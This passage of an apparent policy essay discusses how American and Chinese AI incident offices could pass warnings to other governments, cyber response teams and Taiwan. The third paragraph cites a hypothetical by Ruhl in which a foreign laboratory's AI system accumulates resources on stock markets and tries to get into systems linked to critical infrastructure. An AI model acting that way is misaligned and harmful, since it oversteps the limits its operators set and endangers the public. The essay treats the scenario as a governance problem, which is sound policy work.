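Washington would probably tell France about an incident through an allied channel, while Brazil might have to rely on news reports. Officials who relay a message can also change it, for example by dropping the warning that the information is uncertain. Forwarding the original with its digital signature would let the final recipient check that nobody had altered it.

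AI safety institutes could help governments understand what a stolen model can do. But the international network of these institutes started in 2024 without China as a founding member, so it is a poor way to reach Beijing's partners.

National cyber response teams are the best route for the first technical warning. They already exchange lists of dangerous addresses, and a team in São Paulo can block a server without deciding which government to blame. Both offices should be free to send these teams such addresses immediately. The offices could use the UN's existing directory of cyber contacts for political questions, such as whether a government ordered the attack, which is quicker than waiting for a new AI body. The governments should publish a warning once it would help hospitals more than attackers.

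An incident may also begin in a third country. Ruhl imagines a foreign laboratory's AI system accumulating resources on global stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. The American and Chinese offices could compare what they saw, but the logs and the power to shut the system down would be elsewhere. Karson and Koh are probably right to start with two countries, because more members would bring more competing agendas. But from the first day, each office should have contacts in every country with a major AI developer or large data centers.

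Taiwan would be the most awkward entry on that list, because Beijing opposes its participation in UN bodies. But Taiwanese cyber response teams already belong to international networks of such teams, so they could receive a warning without anyone first settling Taiwan's status.
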